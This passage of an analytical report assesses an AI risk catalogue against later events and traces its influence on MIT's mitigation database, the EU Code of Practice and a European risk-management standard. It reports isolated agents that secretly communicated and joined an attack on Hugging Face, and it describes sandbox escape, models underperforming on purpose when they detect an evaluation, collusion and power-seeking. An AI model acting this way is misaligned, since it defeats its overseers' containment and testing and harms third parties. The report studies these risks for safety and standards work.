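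The catalogue leaves out most measures that ISO/IEC standards already cover. This choice is the easiest to defend because it avoids duplication, and it probably explains why cybersecurity, a mature field, has only five measures. A team could fill the gap with the standards themselves or with the profile by Barrett and colleagues.

### Comparing entries with later events

By December 2026 there was much more evidence about some of the risk sources than in 2024. One entry in the catalogue describes an AI system that bypasses its sandbox, an isolated environment for training or testing, by exploiting flaws in the software or hardware or by manipulating the people in charge. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, investigated a case in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate (*Brief independent investigation of agents’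 behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The technology news site The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

The risk source has therefore held up well, although it describes one system escaping rather than hundreds cooperating. The matching entry on sandboxing has not held up, because it states that dangerous outputs produced during testing "will be contained". This was too confident even in 2024, because the same part of the catalogue explains how a sandbox can fail.

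The catalogue's entry on persuasion is cautious. It describes models that convince users of incorrect information, and notes that this ability sometimes grows with model size. Hackenburg and colleagues, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), tested AI systems against professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of a persuasion tournament. Across four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people, the AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the experts chose their own issues, researched them in advance and could win £1,000.

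The AI's advantage seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly, since coached experts could tie with an AI that had to write at human speed and length. The entry's focus on incorrect information therefore looks too narrow, because a large number of accurate facts may also persuade people. This part of the catalogue offers no measures for persuasion, but the result suggests a possible one, limiting the length of answers on contested topics. It is unclear whether this would work outside an experiment, and users might dislike it.

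The entry on weapons says that "Current systems do not significantly aid a malicious actor in these tasks", though it adds that there were early signs. That statement is now out of date. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in 2025, it applied the safeguards for "High" biological and chemical capability as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, judged that Claude Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. By September it considered that Claude Fable 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 puts that model in the same category.

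Anthropic has a second threshold, for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons, and judges that its models have not reached it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the November model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has not reached it. Mowshowitz quotes results from trials in which teams used the model on two research scenarios. Each scenario had 16 participants, and 13 in one and 14 in the other thought the task would have been impossible within 16 hours without the model. But no team's report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still made frequent errors of judgment. Mowshowitz doubts that this method would detect a decisive improvement in advance.

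The rest of the weapons entry is less dated. It describes filtering as a partial remedy that jailbreaks can defeat, and developers still depend on similar safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone, with strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

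The role of AI in cyberattacks has changed in a similar way. The catalogue describes general-purpose models as helping people find software flaws, and cites a survey from before such models were common. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), with the right tools and access, GPT-6 Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

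Descriptions of how something can go wrong have generally stayed accurate longer than statements about what current systems can do. This matters for text meant for standards because committees revise standards slowly. A committee that copied the weapons entry today would need to delete the sentence about current systems or replace it with an assessment that states its date.

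## What can be shown about its use

Researchers at MIT copied the catalogue's measures into a public database in 2025, which is its only well-documented use. The EU's Code of Practice and JTC 21's draft standard on risk management resemble the catalogue in places, but there is no public evidence that their drafters took anything from it. There is also no public evidence that a company has used it as a checklist, although such evidence would be hard to find.

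### Why copying is hard to trace

The catalogue's public-domain notice lets anyone copy its entries "with or without attribution", so a committee that used them would have no reason to say so. JTC 21's drafting is also confidential, and ETUC advises its newsletter readers to ask their national standards body for details of drafts.

Similar wording is weak evidence that a later document used the catalogue. The catalogue's entries were compiled from published research and its definitions taken from laws and standards, so a later document may match it simply because it used the same sources. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), JTC 21's draft standard prEN 18228, defines "state of the art" almost exactly as the catalogue does. But the catalogue quotes the Commission's request for standards, while the draft cites ISO/IEC Guide 2, an older guide to the vocabulary of standards, so neither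 needed to take the definition from the other.

A long passage that matched an entry in the catalogue and no earlier publication would be much better evidence. Gipiškis and colleagues avoided copying significant pieces of text from their sources, so a passage like that would probably have come from the catalogue. The catalogue's spelling mistakes could also help identify copied text. One entry title contains "non-decomissionability" and another has "watermaking", though a competent editor would have corrected both in any text that reused them.

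The catalogue's descriptive style also makes its use harder to see. Its entries don't recommend anything, so a company can't announce that it follows the catalogue the way it can with the risk management profile by Barrett and colleagues, which sets out practices and controls for developers. The usual signs of adoption, such as compliance statements or audits, are therefore unlikely to appear even if safety teams consult the catalogue regularly.

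### MIT's database of mitigations

*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) lists 831 mitigations, meaning actions that make a risk less likely or less damaging, taken from 13 documents published between 2023 and 2025. The catalogue supplied 83 of them, a tenth of the total. Only three documents supplied more: a profile on generative AI from the American standards agency NIST (203), a British government paper on frontier AI safety (170) and the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index (87). The Berkeley profile by Barrett and colleagues supplied 80, and the third draft of the EU's Code of Practice supplied 16.

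The catalogue has 83 entries labelled "risk management measure", the same number that the MIT team took from it. The team intended to take only items that met its definition, but the match suggests that it took every entry with the label, including the mislabelled one on disagreements over release strategy. The team tried using language models for the extraction, but they sometimes missed mitigations, merged them or made them up, so people checked the results against the documents.

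The researchers then sorted the mitigations into four categories and 23 subcategories:

| Category | Mitigations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Operational process, such as testing and monitoring | 295 | 36% |
| Governance and oversight | 248 | 30% |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | 21% |
| Technical and security | 101 | 12% |
| Unclassified | 16 | 2% |

The paper gives these totals for all 13 documents together, so they do not show how most of the catalogue's measures were classified. An earlier post, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), puts one of the catalogue's entries, on System-Theoretic Process Analysis, under risk management, a subcategory of governance.

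Only one of the 83 did not fit anywhere. It describes training a model so that modifying it for malicious purposes becomes too expensive. This is a little odd, because the taxonomy has a subcategory for technical safeguards against exploitation. Five of the Berkeley profile's 80 items also did not fit, among them "Safety-first culture" and "Interdisciplinary collaboration". The catalogue probably had fewer such items because it favours separate technical steps, which are easier to classify than an organisation's habits.

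The MIT team's format had fields for each mitigation's identifier, name and description, but none for how well established it is. The MIT paper's appendix therefore lists the entry on expensive modifications without the label that marks it as one of the catalogue's 15 experimental measures. Somebody choosing safeguards from the collection could easily mistake a research idea for accepted practice. Gipiškis and colleagues designed the entries to make sense on their own, but the label is separate from the description and is easy to leave out.

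The MIT team also praised the way the catalogue connects risks with remedies, calling it "a promising approach" in the post and classifying its mapping of mitigations to risks as "explicit" in the paper. This is generous, because only some entries name the measure or risk source they relate to, as the one on robust overfitting names adversarial training. Most only share a heading with possible counterparts. Saeri and colleagues consider a full mapping between mitigations and risks a critical next step and suggest building on the catalogue's approach. Such a mapping would fix one of the catalogue's main weaknesses.

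The catalogue's inclusion among the 13 documents within a year of its release is a modest sign of recognition by people who know the field. The researchers started with documents they already had, followed up references and looked for work by prominent authors and organisations. They describe their selection as "foundational, widely discussed documents". They did not assess whether any of the measures work or what they cost, and they did not use the 109 risk sources, which are not mitigations.

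Most of the other visible follow-up work is by the catalogue's own authors, in Chin's expanded classification and the paper by Ziosi and colleagues. A limited search found no other papers or official reports that make substantial use of the entries, though it could easily have missed some.

### The Code of Practice

The Code's chapter on models with systemic risk, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), defines a "systemic risk source" as a factor that might give rise to systemic risk, alone or in combination with other factors. The catalogue defines a risk source in nearly the same way. The Code's second draft was even closer, because it used the catalogue's word "elements", according to MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis*. But the catalogue took its definition from ISO 31000, and the Code's drafters could have done the same.

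An appendix to the chapter lists 37 potential sources of systemic risk. There are 14 capabilities, 10 propensities (tendencies to behave in a certain way) and 13 other factors, such as access to tools or weak security. Companies that sign the Code are supposed to consider these when they identify systemic risks, and the list is explicitly not exhaustive. Some of its items have close counterparts in the catalogue and others have none:

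| Source in the Code | Closest risk source in the catalogue |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | Misuse of AI systems to assist in the creation of weapons |
| Ability to know when it is being evaluated | Situational awareness |
| Self-replication | Self-proliferation |
| Vulnerability to theft or leakage of the model | Model weight leak |
| Vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails | Harmful fine-tuning of open-weights models |
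| Automating AI research and development | None |
| Power-seeking | None |
| Colluding with other AI systems | None |
| "Lawlessness", or acting without reasonable regard to legal duties | None |

The matches are weak evidence of borrowing, because AI safety researchers had discussed these dangers for years and almost any competent drafter would have included weapons and model theft. The catalogue also does not sort its entries into capabilities and propensities, as the Code does. The last four rows show that the Code's drafters must have had other sources, even if they also used the catalogue.

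Some of the catalogue's risk sources appear elsewhere in the Code as conditions for good testing. Benchmark contamination is not among the 37 sources, but the Code's definition of a sound evaluation mentions keeping test data out of training and respecting canary strings. The catalogue lists conflicts of interest among auditors as a danger, and the Code defines an "independent external" party as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. These provisions resemble the rules that Gipiškis and colleagues expected others to derive from the catalogue's descriptions of what can go wrong, though the drafters may never have opened the catalogue.

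The catalogue and the Code define "state of the art" differently. The catalogue limits the term to consolidated findings that practitioners accept as good practice, while the Code uses it for the forefront of research, governance and technology, "beyond best practice". If a company preparing to follow the Code used the catalogue's experimental label to remove immature measures, it might therefore remove some that count as state of the art under the Code.

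A web search found no submission on the Code by the AI Standards Lab and no evidence that any of the six authors helped draft the Code. Chin co-wrote a 2025 review comparing company practice with the draft Code, which shows that at least one of the six was studying it, but not that any of them influenced its text.

The catalogue could still be a useful companion to the Code, which usually gives each risk source only a phrase. For example, the Code mentions that a model may detect when it is being evaluated. The catalogue explains how the model might then underperform so that its developer considers it safe to release. A safety team writing risk scenarios would find the longer description more helpful.

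### The draft standard on risk management

JTC 21 sent prEN 18228 out for comment in May 2026. The free sample from CEN-CENELEC contains the table of contents, the scope and many of the definitions, but not the annexes. According to the contents, Annex A gives examples of "hazards and related risk scenarios, hazardous situations and harms". It is about five pages long and "informative", meaning it sets no requirements.

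The annex that the working group planned in 2024 was also going to list possible measures. The title of Annex A does not mention any, and the draft instead sets out a hierarchy for risk control in its main text. In product safety, such a hierarchy normally puts removing a danger through design first, then adding protections, then giving warnings. The catalogue does not rank its measures, so a drafter would have to sort them before using them in that hierarchy.

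Annex A could hold only a small part of the catalogue, whose entries fill more than 40 pages. The difference in vocabulary is a smaller obstacle. The draft uses "hazard" where the catalogue uses "risk source", but Gipiškis and colleagues regard the two as essentially the same concept and have no strong opinion on which word to use, so a drafter could replace one with the other.

Filling in the rest of the draft's chain of terms would take more work. For software that ranks job applicants, the chain might look like this:

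1. **Hazard:** the model's outputs are more biased than its training data.
2. **Risk scenario:** an employer uses the ranking to decide whom to interview.
3. **Hazardous situation:** a qualified applicant from a disadvantaged group depends on that ranking.
4. **Harm:** the applicant loses the chance of a job because of discrimination.

The catalogue's entry on bias amplification is a single sentence and covers only the first step. Other entries cover more steps, but they do not consistently separate the four.

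The draft also has a narrower scope than the catalogue, covering risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It considers damage to property, the environment or critical infrastructure only where this can affect those three. The catalogue's entries on bias and privacy would fit easily, but including those on energy consumption and unstable financial markets would require an argument about how people's health, safety or rights might suffer.

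None of this shows that Annex A contains text from the catalogue, and there is some reason to expect little of it. ETUC reported in December 2025 that the working group had set aside earlier contributions to finish the standard faster, and planned to start a separate "Risk Catalogue" project in 2026 that would build on them. ETUC did not say who had written these contributions. The Lab may well have been among the contributors, since Holtman had prepared the style guide for contributions to the 2024 annex, but no public document confirms it.

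That project may already have a place on JTC 21's work programme. In July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, listed a technical report in preparation called "AI Risks - Check List for AI Risks Management". A JTC 21 dashboard published by ETUC in September 2024 listed a work item with the same title, which the risk management standard had superseded. The new report could be the "Risk Catalogue" project under its former name, but the data sheet does not link the two. A technical report provides information and sets no requirements, so following it would not give a company the presumption of conformity.

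The same data sheet listed prEN 18228 as still under development. Mills reported that the main duties for high-risk systems now begin on 2 December 2027, so JTC 21 has some time left. The draft on quality management had difficulties at the enquiry step early in 2026, but Portail Qualité listed it as published by July. A difficult enquiry therefore need not delay prEN 18228 for years, though the Commission must still cite the finished text in the Official Journal.

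ISO/IEC TS 25568, a planned international document giving guidance on the risks of generative AI systems, is closer to the catalogue's subject than either European document. The joint AI committee of the standards bodies ISO and IEC is preparing it. ETUC mentioned the proposal in September 2024, a month before the catalogue came out, and the project was still in development in July 2026. Neither ETUC nor Portail Qualité connects the project with the Lab.
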